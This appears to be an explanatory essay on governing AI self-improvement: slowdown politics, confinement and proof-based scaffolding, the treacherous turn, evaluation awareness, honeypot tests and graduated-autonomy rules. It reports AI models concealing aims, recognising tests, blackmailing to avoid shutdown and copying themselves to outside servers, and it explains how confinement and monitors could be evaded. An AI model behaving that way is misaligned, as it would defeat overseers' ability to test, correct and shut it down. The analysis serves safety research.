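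Amodei seems to treat companies in democracies as rivals who would hold back if they could check on one another, but to see competition with China as a contest that the wrong side might win. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on selling it advanced chips. This makes an agreement difficult, since China would have to cooperate with a plan meant to keep it behind.

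*Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies needed to "pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access. In a Stag Hunt, a player should match a rival's restraint. But a company gives up much less by letting evaluators in than by holding back a model, so Altman's promise is weak evidence that OpenAI would match a rival's bigger sacrifice.

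Elon Musk, who founded xAI, replied that "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That describes a game in which every company starts a self-improvement loop regardless of what its rivals do, since withholding a release does not stop the loop inside the company.

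Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". For someone who thinks this way, the winner's advantage outweighs the shared damage, and holding back means losing. Alberto also reports that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to shut China out of AI governance. On this view, Amodei was trying to gain an advantage in the race, and his offer to slow it down was not to be trusted.

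The two governments have kept talking despite this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei applauds the White House for setting up an incident hotline with China and encouraging further cooperation. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither government would learn from it how far the other's companies had gone with self-improvement.

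Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to who proposed the slowdown. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive suggested that everyone slow down, and Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. An agreement that freezes companies' positions does benefit the leader more than its rivals. This is a good reason to let someone else set the limit, but a weaker reason to have no limit.

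### Fourteen days alone, sixty to ninety together

In his November essay, Amodei asks for legislation that would include embedded evaluators and a waiting period before companies use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. He suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. The difference gives a rough idea of how much the company thinks it can hold back if its rivals don't.

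In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if Anthropic can no longer stop its AI after six more generations of Claude, the waits until then will add up to 84 days. He thinks the company should stop at once, whatever OpenAI does. This position is known as SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", and the writer Scott Alexander has argued against it.

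Conitzer's model shows that the two sides could disagree without either being confused, if they differ on whether each company's process adds its own risk. If it does, stopping alone removes some of the danger, and above r = 1 it is also in the company's own interest. If a second process adds no risk, stopping alone prevents no damage unless it persuades others to stop. The SURA plan then depends entirely on its second half, raising awareness.

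Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Someone in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt should say yes. Anyone who would still refuse must think that the benefits exceed the damage even when everybody goes ahead, which would mean that competition is not the real obstacle to a pause.

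### Checking that a loop stays below a limit

Whichever game the rivals are playing, they need to know what the others are doing. Suppose they are in a Stag Hunt with r = 3/2, and A thinks there is an even chance that B has secretly started. That is too high for A to hold back. If inspectors who would find a hidden process 80 percent of the time find nothing, the chance falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17

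and A can safely wait. If they would find it only 30 percent of the time, the chance falls no further than 41 percent, and A should still start. A weak inspection could therefore cost a good deal and change nothing.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, inspectors also need the power to impose a penalty. At r = 3/4, each player gains an extra 1/4 of the benefit of self-improvement by starting. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to be more than 1/2 of the full benefit to deter anyone.

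To enforce a 60-day wait, an inspector has to establish when the company finished training a model, whether that model was significantly more capable than earlier ones, and whether anyone used it for capability research before the 60 days were over. The company's records can show when training finished, but the company could use an unfinished version before the 60 days began unless the rule also covered those. Whether the model is significantly more capable depends on the choice of tests. Its use is the hardest to check if safety research is exempt, as it is under Anthropic's rule, because the model may be running all day for permitted purposes and the inspector would have to read the work to find out whether any of it was capability research.

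Embedded evaluators are the best available answer because they can look at the work itself. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with some, but Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. To recognise a self-improvement loop, an inspector may need to see the details a company most wants to hide from competitors.

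Tech Trenches suggests, in effect, that software should enforce the rule. Its author runs coding agents under written instructions, and one of them twice ignored a prohibition written in capital letters. He concluded that only restrictions built into the code are reliable, and he sees the 14-day wait as another written instruction. A company could instead block a new model from its capability research systems and let an evaluator control access. That would make accidental violations much less likely, but staff could still label capability work as safety work.

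Little groundwork for measuring self-improvement exists outside the companies. Chen and colleagues identify measurement good enough for governance as the most neglected area of self-improvement research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a blueprint, published by a frontier developer in June 2026, under which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would measure recursive self-improvement. Such a body could measure American companies by the same standard and, if it had legal powers, inspect them too.

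It would not solve the problem between countries. Neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to let the other's evaluators read its companies' research, so each would have to rely on evidence visible from outside, such as the number of chips in a data centre. That evidence would not show whether people or AI systems were directing the research.

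## Proposals to test an AI in confinement before giving it more power

Even a company that hides nothing from inspectors can't show them how its AI would behave with more power. One way to find out is to confine the system, test it, and give it more power only if the results are good. The philosopher David Chalmers and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro each proposed a version of this years before today's language models. Both were considering self-improving systems, so their proposals restrict the self-improvement loop as well as what a system can do in the world.

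### Chalmers's leakproof worlds

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers suggests that people should first create advanced AI inside simulated worlds. A robot in our world could hurt people and would compete with them for space and energy. A system in a simulated world could act freely without touching anything outside. People could watch it in many environments before deciding whether to let it into ours.

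He had already presented the idea in a talk. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), an account of that talk, he thought simulated evolution was the most promising way to produce ever more intelligent systems, ahead of direct programming, learning and copying the human brain. Evolution needs an environment, so the same simulation could both produce the systems and confine them.

A leakproof world would have to meet two conditions:

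- Nothing gets out. The laws of the simulated world must not allow any action that lets a system escape. Chalmers's slogan for this is "no red pills", after the pill in the film *The Matrix* that takes people out of a simulation.
- Nothing about people gets in. They must not talk to the system or give it human texts, and they should remove any quirks that would reveal that somebody designed its world.

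The second condition is necessary because a system that knows about its builders can try to persuade them to let it out. It could describe the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save in the coming months. Chalmers thinks a system far more intelligent than people could work out exactly what to say. It might not need to talk to its observers if it had read enough human writing to predict how they would react to its behaviour.

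Complete isolation would also defeat the purpose. Chalmers calls a truly leakproof world impossible, "or at least pointless", because an AI that nobody can observe is no use to anyone, and whatever people observe may influence what they do next. For example, a medicine designed by a confined system can help people only if they take it, at which point the system's work is affecting their bodies.

Chalmers thinks even imperfect confinement is worth having. It would almost certainly fail to hold a superintelligence that tried to escape, but it could give people time to study weaker systems. If the results were good, people would first allow limited communication, and later connect the system to machines in our world and give it access to its own code.

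Systems inside the simulation could in principle build better ones over many cycles, though the computer running the simulation would limit their speed. One design makes this self-improvement harder by running the systems' minds separately from the simulated physics. A system that examined its own body would then never find its brain and could not easily rewrite it. Chalmers accepts the slower progress because people could study early systems without worrying about an intelligence explosion.

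Chalmers also suggests a restriction that doesn't depend on confinement. Designers could give the first systems a strong aversion to creating successors, study them, and only then decide whether to build a generation that might create successors. If a system turned out badly, people could leave it isolated or slow down its simulated world. He is reluctant to switch that world off, because doing so would be a form of genocide if the systems inside were conscious.

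Today's language models fail the second condition from the start because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, some of it about how people test AI. Developers can still control what a model connects to, but they can't keep it from knowing about the people watching it.

### Omohundro's scaffolding

Chalmers would rely on observation, whereas Omohundro wants mathematical proof. Omohundro (2011), in *Design Principles for Safe AGI*, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to beat strong opponents at chess. In pursuit of that goal, it would resist being switched off and would seek more computers, more copies of itself and better algorithms. Almost any other goal would have a similar effect, as Salib also argues. Omohundro therefore wants limits that hold whatever a system's goals are.

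People may need capable AI to design safe limits for more capable AI. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro (2013) compares this problem to building a stone arch. A half-built arch falls down, so builders lay the stones on a wooden frame and remove the frame once the arch can stand by itself. AI systems with strict limits would be the frame.

The work would go in stages:

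1. People build a first system, S₁, on ordinary present-day hardware and prove that it stays within strict limits.
2. S₁ helps to design hardware that people can model more exactly. It also helps to design S₂, which has fewer constraints but stronger formal guarantees.
3. S₂ improves on these designs and helps to design S₃, and so on.

S₁ would also work on problems beyond its successor, including defences against harmful AI, a social contract for AI systems, and a statement of human values that a machine could use.

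Omohundro lists five properties to prove:

- The program runs only on specified hardware.
- It uses only specified resources.
- It shuts down reliably in specified conditions.
- It improves itself only in specified ways.
- No computation it starts violates these properties.

Without the last property, a program that could not rewrite itself might start another program to do the rewriting. Together, the five properties would stop the chess robot from acquiring more computers even if its goal still gave it a reason to. They also demand less than the Gödel machine does, because the proof must show that a system stays within limits, not that a change to it will be useful.

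To prove such a property, people first write a formal model of the processor, its machine language and the operating system. They then show that every possible run of the program in that model stays within the limits, whereas a test covers only the runs somebody has tried. Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, points out that programs for checking proofs are short enough for people to inspect directly. In the later stages, people could therefore accept S₁'s proof about S₂ without trusting S₁. They would still need to trust the checker and the formal model, and make sure that the proof establishes the property they want.

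A safety proof can still fail in practice if its model of the machine is inaccurate. Omohundro cites an attack in which one virtual machine extracted a secret key from another on the same computer, using information that leaked through a shared part of the processor. A system with a reason to break its limits would look for gaps like this. He also describes how Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed that a compiler could insert a back door that appears nowhere in the source code. People would therefore need to verify every level of the machine, not just the AI program.

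Physical machines also fail by chance, for example when a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, so people can prove at most that a violation is very unlikely. If the chance is one in a million per machine per year, 10,000 machines running for ten years have about a 10 percent chance of at least one violation. This estimate assumes that faults happen independently, but a hostile system might try to cause them.

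Omohundro therefore wants systems that also prefer to obey their limits. He would not rely on this preference alone, because a system that prefers to obey a rule may still interpret it differently from the people who wrote it.

A deeper problem with the strategy is that nobody knows what to prove in its later stages. "Does no harm to people" has no exact meaning, unlike "uses no more than this much memory". In *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, Omohundro (2015) acknowledged that properties are harder to specify for systems that act directly in the world, and he put off describing his approaches to them. Omohundro's later paper with the physicist Max Tegmark, as Downes summarises it, also puts easier problems, such as provable cybersecurity, before a requirement like "don't drive humanity extinct".

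In *Autonomous technology and the greater human good*, Omohundro describes the aim as powerful systems with "a high confidence of safety at each stage of development". He explains clearly how to get that confidence for the first system, S₁. But each constraint that people later remove is a property they knew how to state, and they would have to replace it with one they may not know how to state.

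Proof has an important advantage over observation. Omohundro wrote in 2015 that an AI taught human morality by reinforcement learning might be safe, but that he couldn't see how people would become convinced enough to deploy it. A system with bad aims could behave just as well as a safe one, so good behaviour wouldn't show that the AI was safe.

### The treacherous turn

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines AI becoming safer as it gets smarter over several decades. Smarter self-driving cars crash less, and smarter military robots kill fewer civilians. Researchers then build a general AI and test it in a sandbox, an isolated environment. It becomes more cooperative as they make it more intelligent, so they let it out, with disastrous results.

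One argument against relying on tests is that an AI could cooperate while it is weak, then pursue its own aims once it is strong enough. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn.

1. A system with good aims behaves well in confinement.
2. A system with bad aims also behaves well there, if it understands that bad behaviour would lead people to correct it or keep it confined.
3. Evidence helps to decide between two explanations only to the extent that one makes the evidence more likely than the other.
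4. Good behaviour in confinement therefore says very little about which kind of system people have built.

The second step requires the system to have aims that extend beyond the test, understand its situation, plan, and avoid mistakes. A chatbot that gives a rude answer because of a quirk in its training meets none of these conditions, and ordinary tests can reveal the quirk.

A system can make a treacherous turn without any change in its aims. *Treacherous Turn*, an Alignment Forum page, explains that a weak agent may get more of what it wants by cooperating and trading with others, but can take it by force once it is strong. It may also then be able to stop its operators from shutting it down, so it has less reason to look friendly.

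Bostrom also describes a treacherous turn that begins without deception. An AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, and at first it does this by being helpful and earning money. When it becomes intelligent enough, it realises that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Earlier tests could not have revealed this plan, because the AI had not yet thought of it.

Another of his cases is especially hard for scaffolding to handle. An AI might accept being shut down if it expects its developers to give the next system a similar goal. It could even malfunction in a way that leads the engineers who investigate to think they have learned something and to trust its successor more. Confining each generation separately would not prevent this, because the AI would affect its successor through the engineers.

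### Why passing more tests may not help

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little a passed test can mean. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a system has bad aims and conceals them, and a 90 percent chance that its aims are good. Let c be the probability that a concealing system passes a test, and g the probability that a good one does. If the results of the tests are independent, the probability of concealed bad aims after n passes is

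0.1cⁿ / (0.1cⁿ + 0.9gⁿ)

If c and g are both 1, the result is 10 percent after one pass, a hundred or a million. If both are slightly below 1 but equal, it is still 10 percent. Only a difference between them changes anything. With g = 1, the figures are:

| Chance that a concealing system passes each test | After 1 pass | After 10 passes | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
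| 99% | 9.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 3.7% | Below 0.001% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.01% | Practically zero |

One test that catches half of all concealing systems is as effective as about 69 tests that each catch 1 percent. The lower rows also assume that the tests are independent. A hundred versions of the same scenario may catch few more systems than one version would, because a system that recognises the first will probably recognise the rest. Estimating a failure rate from a long run of good results has a similar weakness, since it assumes that the system will behave the same way after it gets more power.

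Ordinary testing still removes systems that don't hide their bad aims. If 80 percent of possible systems are good, 10 percent are openly bad and 10 percent conceal bad aims, a perfect test for open misbehaviour removes all the bad systems except those that conceal their aims, which cuts the chance of a bad system from 20 to about 11 percent.

Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* objects that the treacherous turn argument may prove too much. He compares it to sceptical theism, which holds that suffering may serve a purpose beyond human understanding, so suffering that seems pointless doesn't count against God's existence. If the treacherous turn argument is right, an AI's apparent kindness would likewise never count as evidence that it was safe, and people could not even rule out that some existing AI was already waiting to turn on them. Danaher thinks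 this could either reduce Bostrom's position to absurdity or give people a further reason to fear AI.

Bayes' rule supports a less extreme conclusion. The possibility of a treacherous turn doesn't raise the initial estimate of 10 percent or justify choosing it. Someone who starts at one in a thousand can stay there after the tests. But people need to base their starting estimate on something else, such as knowledge of how the system was trained. They can also look for evidence that a deceptive system would find harder to fake.

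### Tests that a concealing system might fail

Testers can give a system what looks like a real chance to misbehave unseen. For example, an agent doing routine accounting might find a password that seems to let it copy its weights to an outside machine, with no sign that anyone is monitoring the account. The password is fake and the machine belongs to the testers. A system that had behaved well only while waiting for such a chance might take it, while one with good aims would leave the password alone or report it.

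Chalmers's isolation, meant to prevent escape, would also make deception during testing less likely, because a system that didn't know about any observers would have little reason to pretend for them. It might still suspect that somebody had designed its world, however, and behave well just in case.

For language models, the value of such a test depends on whether the model can tell that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on models they had trained to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The trained models took far fewer covert actions in tests, but they also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were being tested. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely, so some of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

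In their 2026 system cards, developers continued to report that models recognised tests, in some cases apparently without mentioning it. Good results are less informative when a model recognises the test, though recognition doesn't prove bad aims, since a model with good aims can notice a test too.

Suppose a concealing system recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in half of the rest. It then passes 90 percent of all tests, and ten passes reduce the probability that a system is concealing from 10 percent to 3.7 percent. If the system learns to recognise 98 percent of tests, it passes 99 percent of all tests, and ten passes reduce the probability only to 9.1 percent. The same test questions can therefore lose most of their value as a system gets better at recognising them.

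Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for instance by basing them on records of real work. This becomes harder as the scenarios become more dangerous, because a model could reasonably infer that a scenario giving it unsupervised control of a power station, for example, is probably a test.

### Inspection of a system's internals

Another approach is to look for signs of concealment inside the model instead of in its behaviour. Suppose an inspection method raises an alarm for 70 percent of concealing systems and 5 percent of good ones. If it raises no alarm, the probability of concealed bad aims falls from 10 to 3.4 percent, slightly lower than after passing a hundred tests that each catch 1 percent of concealing systems. If it raises an alarm, the probability rises to 61 percent. That would justify withholding a new power, even with a 39 percent chance that the system was harmless.

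Nobody yet knows the true rates for any such method. To measure them, researchers need systems that they know are concealing bad aims, and so far they have had to create these on purpose. A system that learned on its own to conceal its aims might look different inside. If developers train a model until the alarm stops, they may teach it to avoid setting off the alarm instead of changing its aims.

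Researchers can combine behavioural tests with inspection of a model's internals. Anthropic, for example, has weakened the internal patterns that a model seems to use to detect tests, then checked whether it behaves worse. Worse behaviour would suggest that the earlier good results depended partly on the model detecting the test. The intervention could also have damaged the model in some other way, so researchers need to compare its effect with that of equally strong changes to unrelated patterns.

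Restrictions on self-improvement also help with inspection. Bostrom warned that an AI might hide its growing abilities, and Danaher notes that it could do so by altering its own code to deceive testers. Omohundro's limit on self-improvement would make this harder, and inspectors could then expect the system to stay the same after they examined it.

### Small steps that make early mistakes visible

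The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that a system would become a skilled deceiver without giving itself away first. He argues that it should be much easier for a system with limited resources to learn human values than to fake them, because lies quickly become hard to maintain. If he is right, a system with bad aims will probably make clumsy attempts at deception while people can still catch it.

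Some models have already misbehaved in tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude 4, when faced with being unplugged, blackmailed a fictional engineer by threatening to reveal an affair invented for the test. OpenAI's o1 tried to copy itself to outside servers and denied it when challenged. Both cases are evidence against the idea that every system with a motive to misbehave will wait until it is strong enough to succeed. They don't show how many other systems waited, since a successful deception would not appear in such a report.

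People can also list warning signs to look for at each step. The signs in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* include concealed errors, attempts to avoid correction, unauthorised access to resources, and a gradual decline in alignment over successive deployment cycles. If a system hides a small accounting mistake, its operators have good reason not to give it a payment card, even if the mistake does little damage.

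But an AI could become deceptive without passing through a clumsy stage. Imagine an AI that chooses news stories and gets a reward when readers label them unbiased. From the beginning, it learns to make stories seem unbiased, whether or not they are. It could gradually learn to influence readers' opinions so that they give better labels, without ever switching from honest answers to obvious lies, and people would see only steadily improving scores.

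Small steps also help only if developers respond well to what they find. Suppose a developer tests 100 systems, of which 90 have good aims and 10 have bad ones. The tests catch nine of the 10, which hide their aims clumsily, but miss the one that hides them well. If the developer discards the nine, one of the remaining 91 systems is dangerous, or about 1 percent. If the developer instead retrains the nine until they pass, and three of them get better at hiding their aims without changing them, four of the 100 systems are dangerous.

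The size of a step depends on how much the system's abilities grow as well as on the powers people add. A self-improvement loop makes bigger jumps in ability possible, so a system could move past the clumsy stage even if its permissions stay the same. Limiting the loop would make staged exposure more informative.

A system that hides its aims could still behave well at every stage until it is strong enough that people cannot stop it. Waiting is risky if its developer will replace it in a few months, unless it expects its successor to share its aims. Some of these systems therefore have a reason to act early, while people can still stop them, but this offers no protection against the rest. A long record of good behaviour is weakest as evidence when a developer is considering granting a power it could not take back.

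## Rules by which agents earn more autonomy

Businesses already use agents to answer customers, edit code and handle purchases, so they must decide how much each agent may do alone, though no one yet has a reliable test for hidden aims. Graduated autonomy applies staged exposure to these agents, with written rules for when an agent gains or loses autonomy. Most of these rules assume that an agent's failures are honest mistakes, which are easier to handle than deception because they leave traces in the agent's record.

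### Five levels defined by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It names each of its five levels after the user's remaining role. Its running example is an agent that helps with a report on generative AI use in the United States.

| Level | User's role | How they share the work | In the example |
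|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request | The user looks for sources, and the agent suggests search terms |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over any task | The agent reads the literature while the user analyses the data |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for advice | The user comments on the draft but can't edit it |
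| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs a signature | The user supplies a password and confirms the format |
| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything | The user can read the logs or press an emergency off-switch |

A developer can keep a very capable agent at level 1 by making it wait for instructions, or let a simple one work at level 5. Autonomy also differs from the range of things an agent can do. A program that runs calculations all day without supervision has a lot of autonomy but can do little harm if its only tool is a calculator. A developer can therefore limit an agent's tools, its independence or both.

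Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They allow two possible exceptions: agents in closed environments, and work so complex that involving the user would make the result worse. The second exception is worrying because a user who can't follow the work also can't tell whether the agent did it well.

Under one proposal, an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, would issue "autonomy certificates" that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would then run its own private tests. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and environment, so a developer who gave the agent a tool for editing databases, for example,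 would have to renew the certificate. Renewal could be quicker for small changes.

Testers would find an agent's level by first letting it work alone, then gradually adding help until it succeeds often enough. An agent that needs no help is at level 5, and one that needs only approvals is at level 4. This test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, but a certificate is supposed to limit what the agent does without help. A reckless agent that needs advice to succeed but never asks for it could be rated level 3.

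### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much control the model has over the running of a program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, then chooses tools, then decides when to continue. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code "beyond predefined constraints". The paper argues that developers should not build agents at this level.

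This definition of full autonomy differs from level 5. An agent that runs unsupervised for a month with three fixed tools is at level 5, but Mitchell and colleagues would not call it fully autonomous. A coding agent that writes new programs but asks before running each one is at level 4 at most, and whether it falls under their ban depends on what counts as a predefined constraint.

They compared product descriptions, industry surveys and research, and examined how autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, accuracy and safety. Several of their reasons concern code that an agent writes for itself:

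- Developers can block a fixed tool from sending data to outsiders. They can't do this as reliably for code that doesn't exist yet.
- Human rules cover the situations people thought of, while the agent can keep creating processes outside them.
- Actions that are safe one at a time can combine to do harm.
- People tend to trust a system that is usually right, including when it is wrong.

In 1980, American computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

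Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could help explain human intelligence, offset human irrationality, or form part of a general AI that helps solve problems such as hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people could build a general AI and still keep some control over it.

Their claim to find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy is stronger than their own review supports, since the review lists efficiency and assistance among the values that can gain from more autonomy. The claim is easier to defend if it covers only the final step to full autonomy, because an agent can deliver most of those gains while a person can still veto its actions. The review also sorts possible benefits and harms without measuring how often either occurs, so it supports caution better than it supports setting the limit at a particular level of autonomy.

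### A promotion rule for single skills

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026), by Weber and Taneja of the company Pheo, gives a rule for when an agent should move up a scale of autonomy. In this scheme, each skill has its own tier, and the agent can never promote itself.

- Pre-L0, observe only. The agent studies people doing the work and produces nothing.
- L0, sandbox. It writes drafts, and a supervisor reviews all of them.
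- L1, draft. It prepares work for real use, and a person approves each item before it has any outside effect.
- L2, autonomous. It acts alone under continuous monitoring, and a person intervenes in exceptional cases.

To leave Pre-L0, a skill needs an observation period and a person's explicit authorization. After that, promotion from one tier to the next follows a formula:

promote if and only if (C1 and C2) and (no scorer or Q1) and H_auth = 1

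The symbols have these meanings:

- Wₜ is the skill's t-th evaluation window, a run of N consecutive outputs. The windows do not overlap.
- ρ(Wₜ) is the correction rate, or the share of outputs in the window that a person had to correct.
- C1 requires ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋ₖ), so the rate must be lower than it was k windows earlier. Weber and Taneja use k = 3.
- C2 requires ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ_corr, the highest correction rate the company will accept.
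- Q1 applies only if the company has a validated program that scores quality. At least a share p of the outputs must then score τ or more.
- H_auth is 1 if a person has authorized this promotion on the record, and 0 otherwise.

A skill is demoted automatically when ρ(W) rises above a limit, ρ_demote, or when a measure of how unfamiliar the work has become rises above another limit, u_max. To regain the tier, the skill must satisfy the whole formula again, with a new authorization.

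### One skill promoted and demoted

For example, a company with no scorer might have an agent learning to pay suppliers' invoices. The company sets windows of 100 invoices and allows at most 5 corrections per window for promotion. After the observation period, a manager authorizes L0. Once the skill has risen above L0, more than 10 corrections in a window demote it by one tier.

| Window | Tier | Corrections | Compared with | Outcome |
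|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L0 | 18 | None | Stays |
| 2 | L0 | 11 | None | Stays |
| 3 | L0 | 7 | None | Stays |
| 4 | L0 | 4 | Window 1: 18 | Manager authorizes L1 |
| 5 | L1 | 6 | Window 2: 11 | Stays, too many corrections |
| 6 | L1 | 3 | Window 3: 7 | Manager authorizes L2 |
| 7 | L2 | 2 | No higher tier | Stays |
| 8 | L2 | 12 | No higher tier | Automatic demotion to L1 |
| 9 | L1 | 8 | Window 6: 3 | Stays |
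| 10 | L1 | 4 | Window 7: 2 | Stays, no improvement |
| 11 | L1 | 3 | Window 8: 12 | Manager authorizes L2 again |

In window 8, a large supplier changed the layout of its invoices and the agent began to read the wrong line. After the demotion, a person again approved each payment. In window 10 the agent was accurate enough, but the formula compared it with a good window from before the errors began, so the skill stayed demoted.

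C1 can cause a worse problem by keeping a flawless agent from ever earning more autonomy. A skill with no corrections in either window fails C1 because zero is not less than zero. A company could fix this by dropping C1 once the correction rate is very low. An agent that isn't improving can also pass C1 by luck. If its true correction rate stays at 4 percent, one window of 100 will have fewer corrections than another about 43 percent of the time.

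The formula also counts every correction equally. If the agent misspells a supplier's name in one payment and sends another to a criminal's account, the rate is 2 percent, which is low enough for the agent to keep its tier. Two similar schemes deal with this. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, recommends at least three work cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third, but immediate demotion after one critical error. Any team member can trigger the demotion. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents' skills, a single safety violation is enough for demotion.

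Weber and Taneja tested another part of their system. One AI model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and another scored the answers on six qualities. When requests moved to a new topic, the average score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear next step was much lower, at 0.770. A different method of producing answers raised that score to 0.905 and restored the average. The pilot gives some support for monitoring each quality separately, though it reports no confidence intervals. No skill was considered for promotion or demotion, so the pilot did not test the formula.

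### What a clean record proves

A manager deciding whether to authorize L2 might want a run of invoices with no serious errors at all. How much such a record proves depends on its length. If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

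(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this rule when some were claiming operations without any deaths or complications. They recommended it for more than 30 cases.

For an agent that pays 50 invoices a day, the rule gives:

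| Payments without a serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2 days |
| 300 | 1% | 6 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60 days |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million | About 164 years |

The second row means that an agent that makes serious errors in 1 percent or more of payments would complete 300 without one at most 5 percent of the time. It does not show that the agent's error rate is 1 percent, or even that it is probably close to that. But an agent with a rate of exactly 1 percent would make a serious error every two days on average, which most companies would consider far too often.

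The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that such cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

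A company can rely on a short record if it limits the loss from each error. Suppose it will tolerate an expected loss of $10 per payment. If 300 clean payments are taken to show an error rate of at most 1 percent, they justify a limit of $1,000 per payment, because 1 percent of $1,000 is $10. After 3,000 clean payments, the limit could rise to $10,000. This works only if the agent is as reliable with large payments as with small ones, and criminals will try hardest to redirect the large ones.

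### Where the calculation fails

Some disasters are so rare that no track record can rule them out. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) finds that 520 clean results only weakly distinguish a harm rate of one in 1,000 from a rate half as high. The results multiply the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, so someone who began with even odds would then give the higher rate a probability of about 43 percent. For harms that occur once in 100 attempts, the same number of clean results is strong evidence. After auditing eight sets of safety tests, Kaur concludes that they are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

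As with tests for hidden aims, one test that distinguishes well between dangerous and acceptable systems can provide as much evidence as many weaker tests. Kaur gives the example of an attack that would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the attack fails, that provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts would for a harm with a rate of one in 1,000.

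The 3/n rule also assumes that future tasks resemble past ones. If all 300 of the agent's successful payments went to regular suppliers, they put no limit on its error rate with new suppliers. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) extends this kind of bound to types of failure nobody has yet seen, but its simplest case still requires test inputs drawn independently from a single fixed source.

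Real failures are often linked. Suppose a theft requires two steps, and each works 1 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that both work on the first try is one in 10,000. If both depend on the same weakness, such as a stolen password that is valid 1 percent of the time, the chance is one in 100. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show that the risk also depends on whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure. In one of their examples, an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four steps in a dangerous task. If every later failure sends it back to the start, this record can support a claim, with 97.5 percent confidence, that the agent has at most a 1 percent chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress, the same record supports that claim for only ten attempts.

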